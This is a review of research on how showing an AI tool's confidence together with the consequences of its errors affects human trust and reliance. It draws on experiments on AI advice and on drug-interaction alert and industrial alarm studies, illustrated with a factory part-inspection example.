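Unlike a consequence indicator, the projected outcomes in these experiments help people judge whether the AI is right. Learning that rain will delay a vehicle helps someone judge whether the AI chose the right one, whereas "motor may fall" is no evidence about the bracket. The screen therefore also has to give the engineer something to check, such as the area of the scan where the tool had the most difficulty.

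### Outcomes under different choices

An interactive view shows what is likely to happen for each action the engineer might take. If she selects "install now", she sees an 8% chance that the motor will fall and an average loss of $16,000. If she selects "inspect first", she sees a cost of $100 and no falls. If the tool rejects a bracket and she wants to install it anyway, the view can also show what will happen if the tool was right. This view takes her more time to use, and she has to think of the right options. Propping up the motor, for example, won't appear unless someone has added it as a choice.

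*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a view for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the study, 25 physicians training in intensive care thought aloud while choosing treatments for four real cases, three with different AI displays and one without AI. In the two interactive displays, physicians selected a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. One display predicted the risk of death, and the other predicted the risk that the patient would need blood-pressure drugs later. Both based their predictions on the 100 most similar past patients and showed how many of them had received the selected combination. They also marked any significant difference between treatments.

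Some physicians used the predictions to choose between plans that already seemed reasonable. One compared doing nothing with giving a drug that removes excess fluid, and chose the drug because the predicted outcome was better. Another saw no significant difference in the risk of death between options and felt free to follow their usual practice. Physicians rarely accepted information that conflicted with their own assessment. Many rejected the AI's indication that two of the patients would do best with neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs.

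They may have been right to, because the predictions came from records of past patients' outcomes. Doctors tend to give less treatment to people who are less ill, so untreated patients can do better for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The factory's view would have a similar fault if it drew its predictions from past brackets. Engineers inspect the brackets that already look suspicious, so inspected brackets might appear more likely to fail.

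Simply listing options can also influence the decision. For one patient, every AI display mentioned fluid-removing drugs in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw one, 12 considered the drugs and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

The study shows how physicians use such a view, but not whether it improves their decisions, because it did not measure accuracy and had only five or six decisions per display for each case. It also tested only part of the pairing of confidence with consequence. The view showed the outcomes of the physician's choices, not the consequences of an AI error, and instead of a confidence score it showed how many similar patients had received the treatment. When that number was below ten, the view made no recommendation, and one physician complained that it "never really provided an answer".

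Designers may want to keep a detailed view closed until the user asks for it, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that letting operators choose how much detail they saw made them no more accurate than giving them a fixed amount. In Rajhans's study, accuracy was highest with the display that offered an optional written reason, though not significantly higher than with the display that showed what would change the recommendation.

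### A prompt that interrupts

The other forms depend on the engineer looking at them. A prompt stops her when she tries to install the bracket, with the message "8% chance of a flaw. Motor may fall. Inspect first?" She can install the cover without seeing a message. This saves her attention for the riskiest parts, but she sees nothing about a part that the software wrongly rated as safe. She may also take the lack of a prompt to mean that a part is sound, when it may only mean that a flaw would do little harm.

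*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot designed to give warnings more readily when the stakes were higher. Fifteen people used it, five each for hiring, financial and legal tasks. At each step, the system compared an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness with an estimate of the user's trust in it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It was designed to respond when the gap exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set lowest for legal tasks because they considered these the riskiest.

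| Task | Threshold | Share of steps above it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.06 | 64.0% |
| Financial | 0.07 | 82.2% |
| Hiring | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The legal tasks exceeded their threshold least often, although they were meant to exceed it most often. The gaps in the legal group were smaller, and the 0.02 difference between thresholds was too small to offset this when the median gap was 0.148. The starting values added to the problem. The system took the chatbot's initial trustworthiness, 0.925, from a general benchmark, while no participant's initial trust was above 0.75, so every session began with a large gap.

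The factory can avoid this mistake by basing its prompt on the checking rule, which directly accounts for the size of the loss. In the chatbot, the stakes affected only the threshold, which was compared with a measure of mismatch in trust, not the danger of an error.

When users' estimated trust in the chatbot was too high, the system displayed a fixed warning that it could make mistakes and that users should verify its output carefully. On 21 of the 26 steps with only this warning, the trust estimate didn't change. Users may still have heeded the warning, because the estimate depended mostly on whether they accepted the chatbot's answers, and someone who checked an answer and found it correct would also have accepted it. The steps with only a warning were also not a random sample, because a hidden researcher decided when to do more than warn.

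The warning didn't include the consequences of a mistake, so the study tested a generic warning triggered by risk, not confidence paired with consequences. A more specific message might work better, but these results can't show that.

The system also found a gap above the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, which is far too often for a warning meant for exceptions. The factory could easily have the same problem, because almost every bracket will score below 99.95% and a prompt based on that threshold would interrupt the engineer nearly every time. A prompt is more useful for a part such as the door latch, which is worth inspecting only when its score is below 60%. It would interrupt her for a latch at 55% but not at 92%.

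## How knowing the stakes changes trust and reliance

A warning that the motor may fall could help the engineer catch more flawed brackets by making her more suspicious of every result (general caution) or better at telling flawed brackets from sound ones (discrimination). Most experiments on stakes can't separate these effects. None of the experiments below compared a confidence score alone with the same score plus a consequence indicator, although in two of them participants learned both how likely success was and what kind of decision was at stake.

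### General caution and better discrimination

Suppose engineers review 1,000 AI outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The table uses invented counts to show what they might decide without a consequence indicator, and two ways an indicator might change those decisions.

| | No indicator | Indicator causes general caution | Indicator improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | 40 | 70 | 70 |
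| Right outputs rejected (of 900) | 90 | 270 | 90 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 850 | 700 | 880 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.81 |

A researcher who counted only the errors engineers caught would report the same improvement, from 40 to 70, in both cases. The two cases would also look alike in an experiment where the AI was almost always wrong, because participants would have few correct outputs to reject.

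The last row uses a measure from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell one kind of thing from another:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong outputs that the user rejects, F is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A user who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero. A user who becomes more cautious in general rejects more of both, so d′ hardly changes.

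General caution is sometimes worthwhile. In the table, it leads to 180 more needless rejections and catches 30 more errors, or six needless rejections for each extra error caught. If a needless rejection costs $300, each extra error caught costs $1,800. That is worth paying for brackets, whose failure costs $200,000, but not for $50 covers. A good consequence indicator should therefore make the engineer more cautious about brackets and less cautious about covers. Researchers can see whether it does only if they report results separately for each level of severity.

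A consequence indicator can improve discrimination only by prompting the engineer to look for evidence, whereas better advice can improve it directly. In *Knowing When to Pass*, a study of risky bets, Elder et al. varied the AI's reliability but not the stakes. More reliable recommendations raised reliance and d′, a measure of discrimination, but had no effect on response bias, the usual measure of general caution.

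Telling people to be careful seems to do little. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images, first alone and then with simulated AI advice. Some were told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice, while the others received neutral information. The group told to be sceptical rejected 55.8% of wrong advice and 14.9% of correct advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% in the neutral group. The statistical analysis favoured no difference between the groups on either measure.

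The instruction looked slightly less helpful when the analysis of accuracy accounted for how well each person had done alone. The sceptical group gained less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to establish. The experiment varied an instruction that people read once at the start, not the stakes. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance.

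### Telling people what is at stake

In two German experiments, students chose between an algorithm and a human expert, knowing the success rate of each. In the earlier one, *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), 143 students imagined running a business that offered a service. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the human experts 60%. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans cost them €0.40 on average.

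Each student considered one of six services. Three could have grave consequences if they failed: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and evaluating criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. Students chose the algorithm 51% of the time for the grave services and 71% of the time for the others, a significant difference.

However, the services differ in more than their consequences. A student might believe that computers forecast the weather better than people but doubt that they drive better, regardless of the instructions. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and some of them later ran an experiment to address it.

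In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) gave 150 students a single business decision and varied only the stated consequences. Half read that success or failure would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half read that failure could threaten its existence. The success rates were again 70% for a computer program and 60% for a human consultant, and students earned €1 for a success.

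When the consequences were minor, 17% of students chose the consultant, compared with 31% when they were serious. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056). It was larger among the 99 business students (12% and 36%), which the paper treats as confirmation. But the published counts imply that the other 51 students chose the consultant less often when the consequences were serious (21%) than when they were minor (30%). These groups are small, and the effect may not hold for people in general.

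Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing confidence paired with consequences, because every student knew both the chance of success and the consequences of failure. But the 70% described the program's overall record, whereas the engineer's screen shows confidence in a single output. Each student also made only one choice between two advisers, so the experiment can't measure discrimination. No group saw the success rates without a description of the consequences.

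If the result holds, designers who show the consequences of errors risk pushing people toward a less reliable option. Students who switched from the program to the consultant raised the company's chance of failure from 30% to 40%, and more of them seem to have switched when failure could destroy the company, because they became warier of the algorithm. A consequence indicator that says "motor may fall" could similarly lead an engineer to trust her own glance at the bracket over a more accurate tool.

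### Small financial stakes and wrong advice

People can also be cautious by declining to answer, if they have that option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

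Three of the experiments varied the stakes. Some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The others had no money at stake. Each cell of the table shows the figure without stakes, followed by the figure with stakes.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available | Answered correctly, AI available |
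|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people; payment rule stated once; AI advice on request | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| 843 people; reminder with every question; AI advice on request | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| 853 people; reminder with every question; AI advice shown automatically | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

With AI available, the stakes made people more likely to decline to answer in both experiments that repeated the payment rule, but not in the one that stated it only once. This may be a reason to show the consequences at each decision, not just in training. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiment without reminders also differed in asking participants to rate their confidence after every answer, which may have encouraged them to guess.

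Knowing the stakes also made participants rely less on the AI. When they got advice only if they asked for it, they asked on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in the first of these experiments, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the next. They also answered more questions correctly.

Even so, the stakes had far less effect than the AI. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. People with AI advice answered at least 92% of the questions and got at most 17% right. At these rates, they lost about 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about 1 cent. In the experiment that measured confidence, the AI raised it from 38 to 74 out of 100 even when money was at stake. People who feel sure of an answer may see little need to consider what happens if it is wrong.

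The experiments can't show whether participants got more answers right because they became better at telling good advice from bad. The advice was almost always wrong, so anyone who ignored more of it would have done better, even if they ignored it at random. With a tool that is right 92% of the time, ignoring more of the advice could make decisions worse.

These experiments varied only the stakes and whether AI advice was available. Participants saw no confidence score for the AI, and the same ten cents was at stake on every question, so they could not use confidence scores or stakes to decide which answers needed more care.

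### Making the danger visible

Ten cents is a small loss, and the students choosing between a program and a consultant faced only an imaginary one. To address this, Hösterey's dissertation on trust under risk used a virtual-reality test in which people could see how far they would fall if they made a mistake.

In one experiment with this test, 65 participants had to walk along a ramp to repair a tall transmitter. They first had to diagnose the surrounding atmosphere and apply the right protective coating to the ramp. With the wrong coating, the ramp could break, causing a virtual fall. Everyone worked at two heights, half a metre and 70 metres.

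An automated aid gave 34 of the participants a complete diagnosis, which they could check against instrument readings. The other 31 had an aid that only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to consult the readings to finish the task. Both aids were always right, but participants didn't know this and were told to verify the results.

People whose aid gave a complete diagnosis checked more readings at a height of 70 metres than at half a metre, and they took longer per repair, averaging 42.6 seconds instead of 38.7. They checked less as the experiment went on, but the decline was smaller at 70 metres. Even at that height, they checked fewer readings than people whose aid gave only a partial diagnosis.

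This is encouraging for consequence indicators, because the participants responded to the danger by checking the output, as the engineer's warning is meant to make her do. But the aid never made a mistake, so the experiment shows that participants were more cautious but can't show whether they got better at telling correct output from incorrect output. It also tested visible danger without a confidence score, and a virtual 70-metre drop is much harder to ignore than a line of text.

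Participants' stated trust in the aid didn't differ between the two heights, even though they relied on it less at 70 metres. A company that only surveyed its engineers might therefore conclude that a consequence indicator had no effect, even if it had changed how often they inspected parts. In a later study in the same dissertation, Hösterey tested whether measures of trust could explain the link between an aid's reliability and people's behaviour. Only a single-question measure explained it, and only when there was a risk.

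### Experiencing a serious error

People can also learn the stakes by seeing the AI make a mistake. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI classify 14 images. Some acted as military operators looking for security threats, and others as social media moderators protecting children from harmful images.

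The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm came on the first image, the last or one in between. A separate group of 117 people had judged which false alarms would be severe. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. The gap was much wider when the error came last, at 2.72 for a severe error and 3.35 for a mild one. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

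The setting may also have mattered, but the evidence is weaker. In the military setting, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with a severe-error group that saw no mistake. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and was not significant. Overall, the setting had no significant effect. Among people who saw a mistake, the combined effect of severity and timing was also not significant (p = 0.08).

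Every AI that made a mistake got 13 of its 14 images right, so the drop in trust after a late, severe error didn't reflect a worse record. Some of the drop may still be reasonable, since the tool has shown it can make a dangerous mistake. But if the engineer becomes warier of everything after one bracket fails, she will spend time inspecting covers that don't need it. Freel and colleagues measured only trust, so they can't show whether participants would have rejected more of the AI's outputs, or whether any extra rejections would have been right.

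Other studies have found different effects of severe errors on trust and reliance. Freel and colleagues cite work by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors by a robot reduced trust more when they came at the start. They also cite an older experiment in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

Whether anyone comes to harm may affect trust more than how serious the setting is. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared 166 people who watched a simulated ultrasound scan for blood clots with 157 people from an earlier study of academic advising. In both settings, some participants saw a human expert make a mistake, which lowered their ratings of the expert. The effect didn't differ systematically between the settings, although a bad scan can be far more dangerous than bad course advice.

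One possible reason is that the technician in the medical study always corrected the mistake and got a satisfactory scan, so nobody saw it cause harm. But Kim and colleagues measured opinions of a human expert, not reliance on an AI, and the two settings differed in more than their stakes. For example, the medical participants watched a short video, while the advising participants used an interactive system.

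### Why higher stakes don't always reduce reliance

In an experiment cited by Filiz and colleagues (2023), Renier and colleagues described algorithmic errors with larger or smaller consequences, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan. The size of the consequences did not affect how strongly people wanted the algorithm improved.

Lyons and Stokes (2012), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, found that participants relied more on an automated tool and less on a human adviser when a simulated military route carried a high risk of attack. But the adviser gave no reasons, and in the high-risk condition always contradicted the record of past attacks. Participants may simply have preferred the source that gave them evidence.

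These differences probably arise partly because people had different alternatives to accepting the AI's output. The students could avoid the algorithm only by choosing a less successful human. People answering film questions could decline, and some did. People on the virtual ramp could check the readings, and they checked more when the fall would be longer. None of these experiments varied both the stakes and the available alternatives, so this explanation is untested. Still, it suggests putting a practical check beside the warning, so that the engineer's easiest response to "motor may fall" is to inspect the bracket rather than just distrust the tool.

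### How severity changes the reading of likelihood

Knowing the consequences can also change how likely an error seems. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) asked people to put numbers on probability words used in medical situations. People's answers depended on how severe the condition was and how common they thought it was. These two effects are hard to separate because severe illnesses are often rarer than mild ones.

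*Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) reports three studies designed to vary the severity of an environmental outcome without varying how common the event was. People took the same probability words to mean a higher chance when the outcome was more severe. One explanation is that underestimating a serious threat usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people lean towards the higher estimate.

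These studies involved no AI, but the same misreading could occur when a display gives likelihood in words. For example, at 99.9% confidence, the pump housing isn't worth a $200 inspection. But if the screen shows that a flaw is "very unlikely", and the thought of a ruined pump leads the engineer to read this as a 1% chance, she will inspect the housing anyway, because she has counted the severity in both the loss and the probability.

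Showing a number instead of a word removes this ambiguity, but people may still give the number too little weight. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary $20 loss or an imaginary painful electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
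| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a nearly certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much when the outcome was a shock. Thinking about the shock seems to have made them largely disregard how likely it was.

A vivid consequence indicator could similarly make engineers rely less on the confidence score. Suppose one bracket has a score of 92% and another has 99.99%. The second is above the 99.95% threshold for skipping an inspection, so the engineer should inspect only the first. If she notices only "motor may fall", she will inspect both. She would be right to inspect the first, but she would have decided without using the calibrated score.

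Readers learn less from a dollar figure than from a sentence, but the figure may make it easier for them to take the probability into account. A reasonable compromise for designers is to describe the consequence in plain words and put two numbers beside it, the chance of a flaw and the chance at which an inspection becomes worthwhile. For the bracket with the higher score, this could read "Chance of a flaw: 1 in 10,000. Inspect above 5 in 10,000. If wrong: motor may fall."

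None of the experiments above tested such a display. A company could test its own by showing engineers the same warning with different scores, and the same score with different consequences. If they inspect more parts when the consequences are worse, but the same number whatever the score, they are ignoring the score.

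## What happens to severity levels in long use: drug alerts and industrial alarms

An engineer may see the warning "motor may fall" several times a day for years, which an hour-long experiment can't reproduce. Doctors and plant operators have had that kind of repeated exposure to warnings. Prescribing software has long graded its warnings about possible drug interactions, and control rooms in refineries and chemical plants give each alarm a priority.

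Most drug alert and industrial alarm systems follow fixed rules and show no confidence score. A drug-interaction alert appears when a clinician orders a drug that may interact with another on the patient's record. Its severity level grades the harm the combination could do to the patient, not the chance that the alert is wrong or the consequences of acting on a wrong alert. Studies of these systems can therefore show what happens to severity levels in long use, but they don't test severity levels shown alongside confidence scores.

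The rules that trigger alerts can be crude. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) counted a year of interaction alerts in 31 primary care practices. The software warned 123 times about giving atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, to patients who used ketoconazole shampoo. Ketoconazole tablets can raise the amount of atorvastatin in the blood, but the skin absorbs almost none of the shampoo.

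### Two hospitals, one with severity levels

The practices in that study belonged to a Boston hospital network that had sorted its drug alerts into three severity levels. Level 1 alerts are for combinations that can kill, and they are hard stops, meaning the clinician has to give up one of the two drugs. The clinician can override a level 2 alert and keep both drugs, but has to give a reason. A level 3 alert is a note on the screen that requires no response. Of the 16,603 alerts, 0.4% were level 1, 22.7% were level 2 and 76.9% were level 3.

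*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that tiered its alerts by severity with one that didn't. Both ran the same interaction-checking service, and the comparison covered 71,350 alerts from a year of logs. An alert counted as accepted if the clinician changed the orders to avoid the interaction.

| Alerts accepted | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
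|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts because the software gave them no way to refuse, so the figure doesn't show whether they took those alerts seriously. These alerts made up only 0.2% of the total, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009), so even a jump in their acceptance from 34% to 100% would raise overall acceptance by about 0.1 percentage points.

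The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since clinicians at both hospitals could override them. But the hospital without tiers interrupted clinicians for every interaction, while the one with tiers didn't interrupt them for the mildest. A slide on the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that acceptance was higher because fewer interruptions caused less alert fatigue. That explanation is plausible, but the hospitals also differed in their severity levels, the form of their alerts, their clinicians and their patients, so the study can't show the effect of a severity label alone.

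Some evidence suggests that showing severity levels would have little effect. Patient Safety Solutions describes a study by Isaac and colleagues in which clinicians prescribing electronically outside hospitals accepted 9.2% of drug interaction alerts. They were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

### The most severe alerts without a hard stop

Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied an academic health centre that had just installed new prescribing software. The software let clinicians override alerts for some drug interactions that had previously been hard stops. Clinicians overrode 193 of about 221 such alerts (87.3%), and reviewers using criteria set in advance judged only one of the 193 overrides appropriate. Clinicians also overrode 95.8% of the other high-priority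 alerts.

An override rate of nearly 90% for the most dangerous drug combinations does not prove alert fatigue, because most of the overrides may be appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that software at a large teaching hospital graded "very severe". Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner.

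The contrast may come partly from different standards, since Edrees's reviewers applied written criteria after the event, whereas the pharmacists were deciding whether to contact a colleague about a current patient. But the results from the two hospitals still show why an override rate can't measure how well clinicians tell important alerts from unimportant ones. A clinician who dismisses 88 of 100 alerts may be ignoring 88 real dangers or correctly dismissing 88 unimportant alerts.

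*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found the same problem on a larger scale. The share of overrides of drug-interaction alerts that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. If the factory's engineers dismiss most of their warnings about brackets, the company will learn little from that until someone inspects a sample of the brackets they let through.

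### Accepting an alert is not the same as avoiding harm

Knowing whether an override was appropriate isn't enough to tell whether the patient was harmed. In cases where the patient received the drug, Edrees and colleagues found drug-related injuries after 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were about twice as risky, but reviewers found no injury after nine in ten of them. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly's review examined harm, and all five reported more of it after inappropriate overrides.

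Accepting an alert can also harm a patient. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes a randomized trial by Strom and colleagues of an alert, nearly a hard stop, meant to keep clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert was extremely effective at changing prescriptions, but it delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately. Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the alert "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people", as Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* reports.

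If Strom's team had measured only acceptance, the alert would have looked like a complete success. A factory could make the same mistake with software that blocks the release of a bracket until someone has inspected it. The block prevents some falls, but it could also keep an emergency cooling fan out of service overnight. Whoever designs such a block has to decide who can override it and how quickly.

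### How process plants set alarm priorities

Process plants use a stricter method than most hospitals for deciding which warnings deserve attention, which engineers call rationalization. According to Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a team checks that a proposed alarm is valid, works out what would happen if nobody responded, and writes down the cause, how to confirm it and how to correct it. The team then records how long the operator has to respond, and only after that assigns a priority. The guidance that accompanies ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, covers similar steps.

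Priority therefore depends on time as well as severity. If two alarms could each prevent a $50,000 loss, but the operator has three minutes to respond to one and three hours to respond to the other, the three-minute alarm should have the higher priority. For the bracket, the deadline is when someone hangs the motor from it.

According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should also have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. By this test, "motor may fall" is incomplete unless the engineer knows what to do about it, such as inspecting the bracket, and has time to do it.

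The standards also limit how often operators should see alarms of each priority. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives these targets. It draws on the ISA-18.2 standard, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users.

| Measure | Target | Plant should act if |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| High priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
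| Medium priority | About 15% | Over 25% |
| Low priority | About 80% | Under 50% |

At 12 alarms an hour, an operator in a plant that meets these targets gets a high-priority alarm about once every 100 minutes. The numbers are recommendations, not experimental results.

exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* discusses whether the 5% target for high-priority alarms applies to the alarms that engineers have configured or to those that operators hear. Emerson applies it to the alarms that operators hear. A plant can meet the target for configured alarms while operators hear a much larger share at high priority. If 50 of a plant's 1,000 configured alarms have high priority, the configured share is 5%. But if a faulty sensor sets off one of those 50 alarms 40 times during a shift with 100 alarms in all, at least 40% of the alarms the operator hears have high priority.

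A limit like this would be hard to apply to severity. Ten of the factory's 100 parts are brackets that could drop a motor, which is already twice the 5% target. The factory could meet the target by relabelling five of them as less serious, but those labels would be false. ISA lists consequence and priority as separate things to determine, and the factory could also keep them separate by describing the consequence truthfully for all ten brackets and limiting how many warnings interrupt the engineer.

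### How alert fatigue develops

People use "alert fatigue" for at least two processes. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) calls one of them cognitive overload, in which the clinician gets more alerts than there is time to sort into useful and useless. The other is desensitization, or habituation, in which an alert loses its effect as the clinician gets used to it. Overload calls for fewer useless alerts, while a desensitized clinician might respond to the same alert in a new form.

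Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Besides drug alerts, the clinicians received reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference to acceptance.

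Those results are consistent with overload, but they come from comparing clinicians, not from changing the number of reminders. Clinicians who get many reminders may also have patients for whom the standard advice is less suitable. The researchers found no sign of desensitization, since acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. But they cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their data could show little about desensitization to drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

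The number of alerts can't be the whole explanation. *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) examined four days of alerts in a teaching hospital system. Physicians saw an average of only 1.3 a day but overrode 95.1% of the interaction alerts, and those who saw more alerts weren't significantly more likely to override them. Bryant and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue doesn't seem to contribute to the high override rate.

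Four days of data don't support a conclusion that strong. When nearly all physicians override nearly all alerts, there is little variation for the number of alerts to explain. The physicians may also have learned years earlier that these alerts were rarely useful, and a week with few alerts wouldn't change their minds.

*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert wasn't relevant, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would usually have been right.

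Similarly, it is worthwhile for the engineer to inspect the brackets, but she goes through a long run of inspections without finding anything. Setting the cut-off purely from the consequences of errors can lengthen that run. In the simulation of security triage, it raised false alarms by about half. People who approve the actions of software agents may face the same problem.

### How severity levels inflate

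Severity inflation is the gradual shift of warnings into higher levels, until those levels no longer distinguish the most serious warnings. Hills analysed a company's alarms for a university dissertation and found that the share marked high priority averaged five to six times the standard's limit. If the limit is 5%, 25–30% of alarms were high priority. At 12 alarms an hour, an operator would get a high-priority alarm every 17 to 20 minutes instead of every 100 minutes.

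Incentives probably explain much of this. An engineer who rates a hazard too low may be held responsible for an accident, while rating it too high takes a few seconds of other people's time at each warning. Removing a warning is risky for the same reason. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) mentions that hospitals may worry about the legal consequences of turning alerts off.

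Software can also inflate severity without anyone changing a rating. The hospital in that study bought its interaction data from a supplier that used four levels, with "contraindicated" above "severe", but the hospital's record system combined the top two. Clinicians therefore saw the same grade for drug combinations that nobody should take and those that a patient might take with care.

A supplier's severity ratings may be too high for most patients from the start. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that suppliers don't have the details of each case, so they rate a generic situation. A cautious supplier will set the rating for frail patients, and healthier patients then set off the same alert.

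Experts also disagree about what severity includes. One expert quoted in that paper argued that an interaction should count as more severe when a safer drug is easily available, because there is less reason to take the risk. The Boston network rated warfarin combined with double-strength trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole at level 2, where clinicians accepted 44.7% of the alerts, while Strom's team came close to forbidding the combination. A 2026 comparison of three databases, *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, still calls for a common framework for grading severity.

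### Whether fewer, better-graded alerts help

The usual reply is that fatigue and inflation come from bad grading, so an organisation can prevent them by showing only the serious alerts. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tried this in January 2014, when its software stopped showing clinicians "intermediate" interaction alerts and kept showing "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The table covers orders that set off a single alert.

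| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% of 19,217 | 3.9% of 4,461 |
| Duplicate order | 7.7% of 18,544 | 7.7% of 23,290 |
| Allergy | 21.4% of 2,274 | 17.9% of 2,199 |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but clinicians may not have changed their behaviour. The logs from before the change don't separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. If there were as many severe alerts before the change as after, and clinicians already accepted 3.9% of them, they would have accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate alerts. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have been enough to raise the overall acceptance rate to 3.9%. The study includes the caveat that a comparison of severe alerts alone might have shown no difference.

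Acceptance of duplicate-order alerts stayed the same and acceptance of allergy alerts fell, although both should also have risen if the number of alerts had been wearing clinicians down. The reduction in alerts may have been too small to matter, since 16.0% of medication orders still set off at least one, down from 25.6%. Clinicians also had to click a "Details" button to see an interaction's severity, so the study tested filtering by severity rather than showing it.

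The change spared clinicians from dismissing about 14,500 interaction alerts in five months, which is a benefit even if they read the remaining alerts no more carefully. But they also accepted 223 fewer alerts, and acting on some of those might have protected a patient.

A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides better evidence. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, describes its design. Each unit switched, in random order, from its existing arrangements to software that warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. The trial measured how often patients received a high-risk combination, rather than how many alerts doctors accepted. Among 9,887 patients, the rate fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 drug administrations. After adjustment for differences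 between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

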